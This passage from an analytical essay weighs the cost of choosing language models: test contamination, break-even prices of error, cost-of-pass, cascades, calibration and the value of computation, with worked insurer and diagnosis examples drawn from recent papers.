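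Parameter count would be a poor basis for the deduction. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain that classical theory guarantees a small gap between training and test performance only if the class of models is simple enough. Modern neural networks are too flexible for this guarantee to apply, yet they often predict well after fitting their training data perfectly. Wilson's explanation is that flexibility does no harm if training favours simple solutions. In one of Wilson's experiments, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that rose with the order of each term did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, whatever the amount of data.

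Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual trained model to good prediction. Wilson cites a theorem that limits the error on new data, with a tighter limit for solutions that have a high prior probability. But the theorem holds for any prior chosen in advance, including one that favours complicated solutions, so it doesn't show that simplicity itself helps. This leaves a gap in the explanation of why large networks work. The insurer doesn't need to fill that gap, because it can measure how well each model reads new files without knowing why.

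### When the test has leaked

All this assumes that the test is fresh. Much of a language model's training text comes from the internet and can include published test questions. A high score may then reflect memory, in which case there is again a reason to apply a correction.

Larger models also seem to gain more when test material leaks into their training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies, steeply at around 100, and larger models benefited more at every level of contamination. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) added translation tests and their answers to training data, and found that scores were inflated on average 2.5 times as much for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion.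 *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) found the same tendency with leaked sentences from speech recordings.

In these experiments, the researchers planted the leaks themselves. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 publicly released models and found that leaks had raised their scores by similar amounts, so the rankings seldom changed. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which model is best, but less so for a buyer weighing accuracy against price, who needs to know the size of the gap in accuracy.

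Suppose the 80% and 90% had come from a published test. If leaks had added six points to both scores, the large model would still be worth 50 cents more per file. If they had added two points to the small model's score and eight to the large one's, the true accuracies would be 78% and 82%. The large model would still be more accurate, but it would be worth $8.20 − $1.50 = $6.70 per file, against $6.80 for the small one.

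Penalizing a model for its size would be a crude remedy even here, because a small model trained on the test data may have a more inflated score than a large one that wasn't. The insurer would do better to test both models on its own recent files, which neither developer can have used.

Even private files become a less reliable test with repeated use. An insurer that tries thirty combinations of model and effort level on the same 200 files will probably pick one whose score was partly luck. Vehtari and Ojanen call this selection-induced bias, and it grows with the number of candidates. The bias may often be small in practice. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred machine-learning competitions in which entrants could repeatedly check their progress against one test set. They found little sign of serious overfitting when a second, unused set decided the final ranking.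 The insurer can run the same check by trying its chosen combination on a new batch of files.

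## What an error costs and what a better model costs

By testing both models on its own recent files, the insurer learns how often each one gets the figures wrong. It still has to decide how much a wrong figure matters compared with the price of an answer and the time spent waiting for it. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put all of these in dollars. (An LLM is a large language model.)

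People who compare models often plot accuracy against cost and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure while at least matching on the other. A cheap model that makes many mistakes and an expensive one that makes few can both be on the frontier, so the plot alone doesn't show which to buy. Zellinger and Thomson choose between them by asking how much the user would pay to avoid a mistake or a delay.

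### The reward for one answer

Their formula for a single question is

reward = −(dollar cost + price of latency × latency + price of error × error).

Latency is the time the user waits for the answer, and its price is what the user would pay to get the answer a second sooner. The error term is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average over many questions is the error rate. The user here is the organisation that runs the system, which may not be the person who suffers from a wrong answer.

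The formula counts only losses, so the reward is never above zero. Losses are enough for choosing between models because a correct answer is worth the same whichever model supplies it. The price of error is the reciprocal of the insurer's λ, so a λ of 0.1 per dollar corresponds to a price of $10.

Some systems can decline a question, for example by handing it to a person. For these systems, Zellinger and Thomson subtract a price of abstention, the most the user would pay to avoid getting no answer. If an error costs $1,000 and a person can do the job for $20, the system should decline whenever it is more than 2% likely to be wrong.

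Whether a cautious model is a good choice can depend on how much a missing answer costs the user. Meta's low-cost Muse Ember correctly answered 21.1% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge and declined 64%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). It got the remaining 15% or so wrong. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10. If the user can look up a missing answer for $1, Ember's average loss is 0.15 × $10 + 0.64 × $1 = $2.14 per question. If a missing answer costs as much as a wrong one, the average loss is $7.89. In that case the user would do better with Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the same token prices and got 34.7% right, for an average loss of $6.53.

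### The break-even price of error

The stronger of two models is worth buying if the errors it avoids are worth more than its extra cost and delay. Setting the two expected rewards equal and solving for the price of error gives

break-even price of error = (extra running cost + price of latency × extra latency) ÷ reduction in error rate.

In this example, a cheap model is wrong 8% of the time and costs $0.002 per answer, while a strong model is wrong 5% of the time and costs $0.05 per answer. Over a thousand answers, the strong model costs $48 more and makes 30 fewer mistakes. If the waiting time doesn't matter, the break-even price is $48 ÷ 30 = $1.60 per mistake avoided. The strong model is the better choice for anyone who would pay more than that to avoid a mistake, even though it costs 25 times as much to run.

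Delay can matter much more than the bill. Suppose the strong model takes 30 seconds longer:

| Price of latency | Cost of the extra delay | Break-even price of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1.60 |
| $0.50 a minute ($30 an hour) | $0.25 | $9.93 |
| $10 a minute ($600 an hour) | $5.00 | $168.27 |

The top row fits a batch of files processed overnight, and the bottom row fits a highly paid specialist who can do nothing else until the answer arrives.

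The user only needs to know whether the price of error is above or below the break-even point. If an error is equally likely to cost $1 or $100, its expected cost is $50.50, which makes the strong model the better choice in the first two rows of the table. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation with different prices of error, and report that the best model often stays the same over a wide range.

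The error rates are also uncertain, and the break-even point depends heavily on the gap between them. If the 8% and 5% came from separate samples of 1,000 questions, a 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points. Leaving out the cost of delay, the break-even cost of an error could be anywhere from about 90 cents to $6. A buyer whose errors cost $100 each can ignore this uncertainty, but one whose errors cost $2 each needs a larger test to tell which model is the better choice.

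### Six models on hard mathematics

Zellinger and Thomson tried their method on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. They compared three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B) with three non-reasoning models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B), all available in mid-2025. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. o3 and GPT-4.1 had the same price per token, so o3 cost more only because it used more tokens.

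If waiting is free, the reasoning models are the better choice once an error costs more than one cent, according to the paper's abstract, or 20 cents, according to its results section. If waiting costs $10 a minute, the threshold is $10 in the introduction and $100 in the results section. Zellinger and Thomson don't explain the discrepancies. Even 20 cents is very low, since a mistake that makes someone redo five minutes of work costs more than that if the person earns over $2.40 an hour.

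The thresholds that assume waiting is free compare the average reward of the three reasoning models with that of the other three, but a buyer picks a single model. A buyer choosing among all six could have faced a different threshold, because Qwen3, a reasoning model, had cheaper tokens than any of the three non-reasoning models. When Zellinger and Thomson compared the models individually, one of Qwen3, o3 and Llama 3.3 70B was the best choice for nearly all combinations of prices.

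These dollar figures are out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists MATH-500, a selection from the same problems, among its "legacy" tests. A buyer can reuse the method but needs current error rates and costs.

Zellinger and Thomson also tested cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes uncertain cases to a more expensive one. They used each of the three non-reasoning models in turn as the first model, and always used Qwen3 as the second. After answering, the first model judged whether its answer was correct, and the cascade passed the question to Qwen3 if the first model's confidence was below a threshold. They set the threshold on 250 questions and measured the results on another 250.

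When waiting cost nothing, sending everything straight to Qwen3 was usually better than using a cascade once an error cost more than about 10 cents. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost 50 cents a minute and to $1,000 when it cost $10 a minute, because a cascade saves time whenever the first model's answer is good enough.

The exception was the cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B. It beat Qwen3 used alone in the vast majority of cases, even with errors at $10,000 each, although Llama 3.1 405B did worse by itself than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to its ability to detect its own mistakes. For example, a first model might be wrong on 20% of questions and pass 30% of all questions to a second model, which is wrong on 5% overall. If the first model picks the 30% at random, the cascade is wrong 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5% of the time. If the 30% include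 all of the first model's mistakes, only the second model's errors on those questions remain. Even if it gets a tenth of these harder questions wrong, the cascade's error rate is 3%, lower than the second model's own.

This result needs checking, however. With 250 test questions and errors at $10,000, each extra mistake adds $40 to the average loss per question, so a difference of one or two questions would decide the ranking. Llama 3.1 405B also graded every answer in the study, including its own. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge that this could exaggerate how well it recognises its mistakes, but expect the effect to be small because the grader could see the correct answer. The grading prompt printed in their appendix has no place for the correct answer. This may be a slip in the appendix, but if it isn't, the model was judging its own answers twice, and agreement between the two judgements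 would be weak evidence that it recognises its mistakes.

### The price of a wrong diagnosis

The break-even formula gives a threshold, but someone still has to estimate the actual price of error. Zellinger and Thomson use data on malpractice lawsuits to estimate it for a medical diagnosis, multiplying the average cost of a lawsuit by the probability that an error leads to one.

They take the average payout to be $500,000, rounded up from a published $485,348. To get the probability, they use Bayes' theorem with three inputs:

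- Two-thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine medical error.
- A doctor has a 7.4% chance of facing a claim each year, or one claim every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, this is about one claim per 100,000 diagnoses.
- About one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. This is their own rough figure, based on an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year.

The probability of a lawsuit after an error is therefore (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100), or 1 in 1,500. This makes the price of error $500,000 ÷ 1,500 = $333. Zellinger and Thomson nevertheless introduce the estimate as "about $1,000" and later use a range of $100 to $1,000.

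The difference affects the paper's suggestion that hospitals may do better to avoid cascades for diagnosis. If waiting costs $10 a minute, a single large model does better than most cascades only when an error costs at least $1,000. At $333, the cascade would still do better. The suggestion is better supported if waiting costs 50 cents a minute, because the error cost then only has to reach $10.

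The $333 is also unreliable because it changes with the error rate. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong, the same number of lawsuits would be spread over five times as many errors, and the price would fall to $67. If one in 1,000 were wrong, it would rise to $3,333. The damage an error does to a patient doesn't depend on how common errors are, so the price can't be a measure of that damage.

The $333 figure is the hospital's expected legal bill per error. It counts 1,499 errors out of 1,500 as costing nothing because nobody sues, even if the patient spends months on the wrong treatment or dies. It also leaves out the hospital's cost of correcting the error and any loss of reputation. If the average error did $5,000 worth of harm to the patient (an invented figure), a hospital that cared about this harm should use a price above $5,000. If it cared only about lawsuits, it would use $333 and might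 buy a worse model than its patients would want.

A single average price per error is also accurate only if both models make equally serious mistakes. Suppose model A is wrong in 5% of cases and its errors do $1,000 of damage on average, while model B is wrong in 4% but misses serious illnesses more often, so its errors do $2,000 of damage on average. The expected damage per case is $50 for A and $80 for B, so A is safer even though it makes more errors. To find this out, the hospital has to record which mistakes each model makes as well as how many.

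### Cost per correct answer

A simpler measure avoids having to price errors at all. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

The cost-of-pass is the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If attempts are independent, it equals the price of one attempt divided by the success rate, since a model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. It is $0.002 ÷ 0.92, or 0.2 cents, for the cheap model with an 8% error rate, and $0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 5.3 cents, for the strong model with a 5% error rate. This measure favors the cheap model whatever a mistake costs, because it leaves that cost out. If a mistake costs $10, the strong model has the lower expected loss per question, at $0.55 compared with $0.80, including the price of the attempt.

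Cost-of-pass works well when a computer can check each answer at almost no cost and a failed attempt does no harm, as with a small program that must pass automatic tests. It misleads when someone has to pay to find the mistakes, or acts on them before anyone notices. Erol and colleagues illustrate this limitation by telling a small model to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On a difficult science test, its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002. The lowest figure for a model answering normally was $8.07, which includes the price of a human expert wherever the expert is the cheaper way to get a correct answer. Random guessing never requires the expert, because with a limited number of options it will eventually produce the right answer. But a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which guess is right.

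Erol and colleagues suggest adding the costs of checking and of failure to the formula. With a checking cost V for each attempt and a loss F for each failure, the expected cost of a correct answer becomes

(cost per attempt + V + failure rate × F) ÷ success rate.

If checking is free and each failure loses $10, the corrected measure is $0.87 for the cheap model and $0.58 for the strong one, so the strong model is the better choice by this measure.

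Zellinger and Thomson raise a different objection, that retrying a question may not help. If a model always gets the same 90% of questions right and the other 10% wrong, its average success rate is 90%, but retrying will never solve the questions it fails. Erol and colleagues largely avoid this problem by estimating a separate success rate for each question. The objection still applies to dividing a price by a published average score.

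In Erol and colleagues' calculations, a human expert has to step in when a model fails, so the expert's fee also acts as a kind of price of error. When they replaced their original pay rates for experts with lower Indian ones, the results shifted slightly towards the cheapest models.

### Where a small model is enough

All of this assumes that the more expensive model makes fewer errors. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the much smaller BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT at sorting text into fixed categories. The small models had extra training on labelled examples of each task, while the large ones got only instructions, sometimes with a few examples.

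On three of the four tasks, the best small model was at least as accurate as the best large one. In sorting news articles by topic, RoBERTa was right 94.6% of the time and cost $10 per million articles. Claude was right 91.4% of the time, cost $441 per million, and took over seven times as long. Claude isn't worth paying for on this task, however much an error costs, because it makes more errors and is more expensive.

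The fourth task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. RoBERTa got 94.84% right for $33 per million reviews, and Claude got 96.45% right for $1,175. Claude therefore makes 16,100 fewer mistakes per million reviews for an extra $1,142, which gives a break-even price of about 7 cents per mistake avoided. That is probably worth paying if a firm's staff have to correct each mistake by hand, but it might not be if the firm only wants a rough count of opinions.

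Valdes Gonzalez instead ranks the models by accuracy divided by cost, with a further deduction for slow answers. DistilBERT comes first on all four tasks, including the film reviews, where it was the least accurate model. The formula leaves out the cost of an error, and the models differ so much more in cost than in accuracy that the cheapest is almost certain to rank first.

The case for small models is stronger when the time limit is tight. If half of all answers must arrive within 250 milliseconds, DistilBERT meets the limit on all four tasks and neither large model meets it on any. But BERT and RoBERTa, which are also small, were slower than GPT-4o on the long film reviews, with typical response times of 480 and 622 milliseconds compared with 345.

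The comparison leaves out the cost of training the small models. The film-review task used 25,000 labelled examples. If a firm had to pay 5 cents for each label, it would spend $1,250 on labels, slightly more than it would save by running RoBERTa instead of Claude on a million reviews. The small model would then save money only at higher volumes.

### How falling prices move the break-even point

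The top models have recently become cheaper. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with $10 and $50 for its predecessor. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex.ai, 2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also down from $10 and $50. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol. At the low end, Muse Ember and GPT-6 Luna both cost $0.10 and $0.50.

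When waiting is free, the break-even price of error is proportional to the gap in running costs. In the example with the $1.60 threshold, cutting the strong model's cost by 20%, from $0.05 to $0.04, lowers the threshold to $1.27. Making the cheap model free raises it only to $1.67, because that model already costs so little. Price cuts to expensive models therefore affect the choice much more than price cuts to cheap ones.

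The fall has been much larger over longer periods. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's article from August 2026, estimates that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before. If both models in the example became 30 times cheaper, the break-even price would drop from $1.60 to about 5 cents. But if the strong model still took 30 seconds longer and waiting cost 50 cents a minute, the break-even price would drop only from $9.93 to $8.39. Once running costs are small, shortening the wait lowers the break-even price more than further price cuts do.

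Users can also pay for speed directly. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 doubles the price per token and returns answers up to 2.5 times as fast. Suppose a request costs 50 cents and takes 100 seconds. At the full speed-up, fast mode would take 40 seconds and cost $1, so the user would pay 50 cents to save a minute. This is worth it for anyone whose time is worth more than $30 an hour, if they would otherwise spend that minute waiting.

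The comparison between small and large text classifiers has also changed. Valdes Gonzalez used prices from January 2026, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens, and argued that moderate price cuts wouldn't alter the conclusions. At Muse Ember's prices, the same film-review prompts and one-digit answers would cost about $39 per million reviews, close to RoBERTa's $33. This assumes that Ember uses the same number of tokens and doesn't reason before answering. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning per review would add $250 per million reviews. A firm choosing today would also have to test Ember's accuracy on the reviews, since Valdes Gonzalez didn't include the model.

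Token prices can be a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same token prices and the same overall score in Artificial Analysis' tests, but Ember costs 14 cents per task and Haiku costs 41 cents. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Artificial Analysis' finding that GPT-6 Astra cost about as much per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's tokens were two and a half times as expensive. The running cost in the break-even formula should therefore be the measured cost of completing the user's own tasks.

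### Should one simply take the most powerful model?

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually use the most powerful model available, because running it costs far less than its errors do. This is often right for short questions, since the state-of-the-art reasoning models they had in mind cost between 1 and 10 cents per question, and few professional mistakes cost so little.

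A better model is less obviously worth its price for the long tasks that AI systems now carry out. Meta's Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, about 50 times as much as Ember's $0.14, and scores 44 to Ember's 36. If those eight points meant eight fewer failures per hundred tasks, which is only a rough reading of a score that combines several tests, Wonder would be worth the extra $6.81 per task when an error cost more than $6.81 ÷ 0.08, or about $85. A mistake in a legal contract can easily cost more than that, but a mistake in a routine summary may not. On one of the tests, which covers business workflows, Ember did as well as Wonder, so a firm that needed only that sort of work would have no reason to pay for Wonder.

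"Most powerful" should therefore mean the model that makes the fewest costly errors on the job, which may not be the one with the highest general score. The recommendation also depends on wrong answers being the only harm a model can do. Zellinger and Thomson's formula can include other harms, and they mention privacy as an example, but their experiments count only errors, running costs and delay. A model can answer every question correctly and still leak a client's records or take an unauthorised action. If a more powerful model is more likely to cause such harms, or causes worse ones, the user has to subtract the expected damage from its reward before concluding that it is worth the money.

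## Choosing a model for each query or each stage

So far, the insurer has used one model for every file. With one file in five tangled, the cheap model was worth $7.00 per file and the strong one $6.00. If the insurer could tell the files apart, it would send plain files to the cheap model, which is worth $9 on each, and tangled files to the strong model, which is worth $6 on each. The average would be 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = $8.40 per file. If sorting is free, choosing a model for each file can't do worse than using one model for all, because the insurer could still send every file to the same model. It does better whenever the best model differs between files.

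The extra $1.40 is the value of perfect information, the most the insurer should pay to learn what kind of file it has. An imperfect clue, such as handwriting, is worth less. Handwriting appears on 40% of files, and for those the insurer should use the strong model, which is worth an average of $6.00 per file. Only one in 15 of the other files is tangled, so the insurer should use the cheap model for them, which is worth an average of $8.33. The overall average is 0.4 × 6.00 + 0.6 × 8.33 = $7.40 per file, 40 cents more than without the clue. The insurer should have a clerk look for handwriting only if the clerk's time costs less than 40 cents per file.

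### When to stop computing

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, developed the theory in 1966. The theory also applies to computation, since working something out can improve a decision just as a new fact can. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this extension to 1968, when Matheson published it and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. In the 1980s, Eric Horvitz, and then Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, developed the idea for AI systems in general.

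The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from computing further, minus the cost of doing so. For a single computation,

value of computation = E[utility of the best action after computing] − utility of the best action now − cost of computing.

If a small program could find the handwriting for 10 cents a file, running it would be worth 7.40 − 7.00 − 0.10 = 0.30, or 30 cents. A computation that couldn't change the insurer's choice would have no benefit, even if it revealed a lot about the file. When no available computation has a positive value, the decider should stop computing and act.

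In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013), a reissue of a 1987 paper, Horvitz argues that a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis when delay is harmful. He counts both a doctor's wait for a program's advice and the doctor's inability to understand the reasons for it as losses.

The formula values each computation as if no other would follow, and Hay and colleagues show that a decider who uses it tends to stop too early. Suppose a quick check comes up positive for 60% of tangled files and 40% of plain ones. One positive result raises the probability of a tangled file from 0.2 to 0.27, still below the turning point of 0.3, so the formula values the check at zero. Two independent positive results raise the probability to 0.36, and switching to the strong model then gains 10 × 0.36 − 3 = 60 cents. One file in five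 gets two positive results, so the pair of checks is worth 12 cents per file. At 5 cents each, the two checks cost 10 cents, so the insurer should run them.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this mistake by defining the value of a computation to include the best sequence of computations that could follow it. Finding that sequence is usually impractical, according to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), though even a short-sighted estimate of a computation's value can be better than none. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. At 5 cents a check, the insurer's limit is an average of 1.40 ÷ 0.05 = 28 checks per file.

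*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this theory to the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) extends it to AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, which must also decide whether to use a tool, gather more evidence or check a result. The classical assumption that computing has no effect on the outside world fails for these agents, because a tool that fetches information may also click a button. The user then has to count the consequences of the click as well as its cost.

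### Deciding how to decide

Deciding whether to compute further also takes computation. The decider could ask whether that computation is worth doing, then whether asking that is worthwhile, and so on without end. People do stop somewhere, and Lin describes the problem in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* as explaining what makes it rational to stop.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, replies that the regress doesn't make the theory inconsistent. If the levels continue forever, they together form a single model of how the agent sees its options, including every way of refining that view. Within that model, the agent takes the option that looks best. This defends the theory but doesn't tell a firm when to stop adding levels. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, ask the more practical question of how to divide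 a limited amount of computing between planning the work and doing it.

A firm with many similar cases can instead work out a simple rule once, in advance, and spread the cost over thousands of them. The rule may not be the best possible one, but it only has to save more than it costs.

### Escalating a single query

In a cascade, the cheap model has already answered, and the user must decide whether to pay for a second answer from the strong model. Let q be the probability that the cheap answer is right and s the probability that the strong model would get this query right. Keeping the cheap answer has an expected loss of (1 − q) × price of error. Escalating costs the strong model's fee, plus the cost of any delay, and leaves an expected loss of (1 − s) × price of error. The user should therefore escalate when

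(s − q) × price of error > cost of the strong model,

or, rearranged, when q < s − cost ÷ price of error.

For the insurer, s is 1, the cost is $4 and the price of error is $10, so it should escalate when q is below 0.6. If it had chosen before running either model, it would have used the strong model whenever q was below 0.7. The threshold is lower in a cascade because the insurer has already spent $1 on the cheap model and can't get it back by escalating.

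A low q alone doesn't justify escalating, because the strong model may fail on the query too. If q is 0.30 and s is 0.35, perhaps because a page of the file is missing, the insurer would pay $4 to reduce its expected loss by 50 cents. The strong model's average accuracy is a poor estimate of s for queries that the cheap model is unsure about, since these are usually harder than average.

The rule also needs a reliable q. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct. Suppose the cheap model's confidence is 0.8 on a group of files, but only half of its answers are right. The insurer keeps those answers and loses an average of $5 per file to errors, although escalating would have cost $4. If the model's confidence is 0.5 but 90% of its answers are right, the insurer escalates and pays $4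 per file to avoid an expected loss of $1.

A user can partly work around bad calibration by finding the best cutoff on past queries, as Zellinger and Thomson did for their cascades. This only requires confidence to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. But the user has to search again whenever prices change, whereas with calibrated probabilities, the user could calculate the new cutoff from the formula.

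Calibration isn't enough either. A model that is right on 80% of files and gives each a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the insurer decide which files to escalate.

### Predicting how much detail a question needs

*VOILA* (Bhope, Jayaram and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to questions about images. The model is fixed, and the system chooses which of five versions of an image to fetch from storage: a written caption, a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail, a heavily compressed copy, a less compressed copy or the full image. A caption may be enough to tell whether a photo shows a plane, but not which airline the plane belongs to.

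For question q and level of detail k, the utility is

U_k(q) = p_k(q) − λc_k,

where p_k(q) is the probability of a correct answer and c_k is the cost of fetching that version. In the main set-up, the costs run from 9.1 for a caption to 120 for the full image. These are relative units that depend mostly on weights the researchers assigned to different kinds of storage, so the savings below aren't savings on an actual bill.

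VOILA has to estimate p_k(q) before it fetches anything. Bhope and colleagues ran each model on labelled questions at every level of detail and recorded which answers were right. They then trained a set of small decision trees to predict success from the question's text alone, using its words, length and type, such as counting or colour. Isotonic regression converts the trees' score into a probability by fitting scores to the success rates observed in past data, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability.

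They didn't rely on the model's own confidence, because it was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones when the image lacked the necessary detail.

The tests covered six models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters and five datasets: general questions about photos (VQA-v2), questions that need several steps of reasoning (GQA), text within images (TextVQA), aerial pictures of floods (FloodNet) and photos from long conversations (LoCoMo). Bhope and colleagues report that VOILA typically cut retrieval costs by 50–60% and kept 90–95% of the accuracy obtained with full images. On VQA-v2, Pixtral-12B answered 68.7% of questions correctly at an average retrieval cost of 45.4, compared with 74.1% at a cost of 120 with full images.

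However, always fetching the full image is a high-cost baseline. Pixtral got 69.2% right at a cost of 63.9 when it always used the less compressed copy. Compared with that, VOILA cut the cost by 29% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. In one case, on the flood pictures, a fixed choice was better on both measures. Qwen2-VL-72B got 76.9% right at a cost of 18.1 when it always used thumbnails, and 75.5% at a cost of 30.3 with VOILA. Choosing per query beats the best fixed choice only if the predictions are good enough.

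Calibrating the estimated probabilities with isotonic regression raised accuracy on VQA-v2 and GQA by about two to three percentage points for every model and lowered costs by 9–17%, according to the paper's table of results (its text says 15–30%). Bhope and colleagues also prove that if no estimated probability is off by more than ε, choosing the level with the highest estimated utility loses at most 2ε of utility. In the worst case, VOILA overrates one level by ε and underrates a better one by ε. If ε is 0.05 and a correct answer is worth $10, the loss is at most $1 per question.

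That guarantee applies to comparing all five levels directly. The paper's procedure for actual use moves up one level at a time and counts the full cost of the new level at each step, although only one version is ever fetched. Suppose λ is 0.002 and moving from the heavily compressed copy (cost 45.4) to the less compressed one (63.9) raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.60 to 0.70. Multiplied by λ, the extra cost is 0.037, which is less than the gain of 0.10, so the less compressed copy is the right choice. The step-by-step procedure subtracts 0.128 and therefore keeps the heavily compressed copy. Comparing all five levels at once avoids this mistake and takes hardly any more computing.

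The whole selection takes 0.45 milliseconds, while even the fastest model takes more than two seconds to answer, so the regress is harmless here. The probabilities may not carry over to new kinds of question, which is a more practical worry. When Bhope and colleagues trained the predictor on VQA-v2 instead of GQA, Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy on GQA fell from 71.0% to 65.6%, though the cost also fell.

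### Cheap models early, expensive ones late

The best model can also change during a single job. Gupta and Li (2026), in *When is a better LLM worth paying for?*, study jobs where a language model supplies data for a calculation whose answer improves in stages. In their main experiment, the calculation is a regression that predicts job applicants' programming scores from 22 other measurements. They deleted some of the measurements at random and had language models estimate the missing values.

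The regression starts with rough coefficients and repeatedly adjusts them. At each step, it uses a small batch of rows to estimate the gradient, which indicates how to change the coefficients to improve the fit. Gupta and Li describe each source of filled-in data by three separate properties:

- Bias is the systematic error in the gradient, which remains however many rows the regression averages over.
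- Noise is the random error, which averaging reduces. Its variance is at most ℒ × [f(x) − f*] + σ², where f(x) is the current loss, f* is the lowest possible loss, and ℒ and σ² are constants for the source. The noise is "state-dependent" because the first term shrinks as the fit improves, while σ² remains.
- Price is the cost of each row used.

Each stage halves the squared distance, R², between the current coefficients and the best ones. A source is usable only if its bias is small compared with R. Among the usable sources, the method picks the one with the lowest cost for the stage,

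price × max(D, E/R²),

where D is a minimum number of rows and E is proportional to σ². Far from the answer, D is the larger term and a low price matters most. Near the answer, E/R² doubles with every stage, so a noisy source needs more and more rows.

Suppose a cheap, noisy source costs $1, $2, $4, $8 and $16 over five stages, while an accurate one costs $5 per stage. Using only the cheap source costs $31, and using only the accurate one costs $25. Switching from the cheap source to the accurate one after the third stage costs 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 = $17.

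With 10% of the measurements missing, the main sources compared as follows. The price is for filling the whole dataset once. A lower loss is better, and complete data would give a loss of 3,354.

| Source | Price | Bias | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, best prompt | $0.188 | 2.87 | 3,665 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.822 | 2.31 | 3,617 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.417 | 2.01 | 3,596 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.158 | 2.37 | 3,596 |
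| Average of Haiku and Sonnet | $4.575 | 1.86 | 3,581 |

Sonnet cost more than twice as much as Haiku for the same loss. Gupta and Li calculate that in the late stages, where σ² determines the cost, Sonnet would be worth using alone only if its price fell to about 82 cents. But averaging Sonnet's output with Haiku's gave a lower bias than either model alone, so a model that isn't worth using alone can still be worth adding to another. The prompt also mattered. With the simplest one, Nano cost almost the same and had a loss of 3,823.

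The switching method started with Nano, then moved to a longer Nano prompt, then Luna, and finally the average of Haiku and Sonnet. It was about as accurate as using that average throughout, but cost about $72 instead of $240. With 40% of the data missing, it cost about $11.50, instead of $30 for using Haiku throughout. With 20% missing, it saved almost nothing over the best fixed source, a Nano prompt.

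Gupta and Li calculate these dollar figures by charging for a row every time the regression uses it, but a firm that has paid to fill a gap can reuse the result for free. If the firm pays only once for each result, the average of Haiku and Sonnet costs $4.58, while buying every source in the switching sequence costs $5.75. They say they wanted a common scale for comparing sources and that reusable data would need a different cost model. The savings would be real where each use requires a new purchase, such as a fresh label from a model or a person.

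### Checking a source with unknown bias

Gupta and Li measured each source's bias by comparing the source with the complete data. A firm with gaps in its data can't do this, so Gupta and Li also designed a method that doesn't require the bias to be known in advance.

The method picks the source with the lowest predicted cost and uses it until the training cost reaches a set budget, B, or another source becomes cheaper. It then runs a trusted check, which gives the true gradient at the current coefficients. A small enough gradient proves that the coefficients are close to the best ones. If the check fails, the method repeats the run with fresh random samples, up to three times in the experiments. After the last failure, it permanently removes the source but keeps any progress that the checks confirmed. It never mixes sources between checks, so each failure can be traced to one source. A source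 that is accurate enough passes each attempt with a probability of at least 3/4, so its chance of failing three times in a row is at most 1 in 64.

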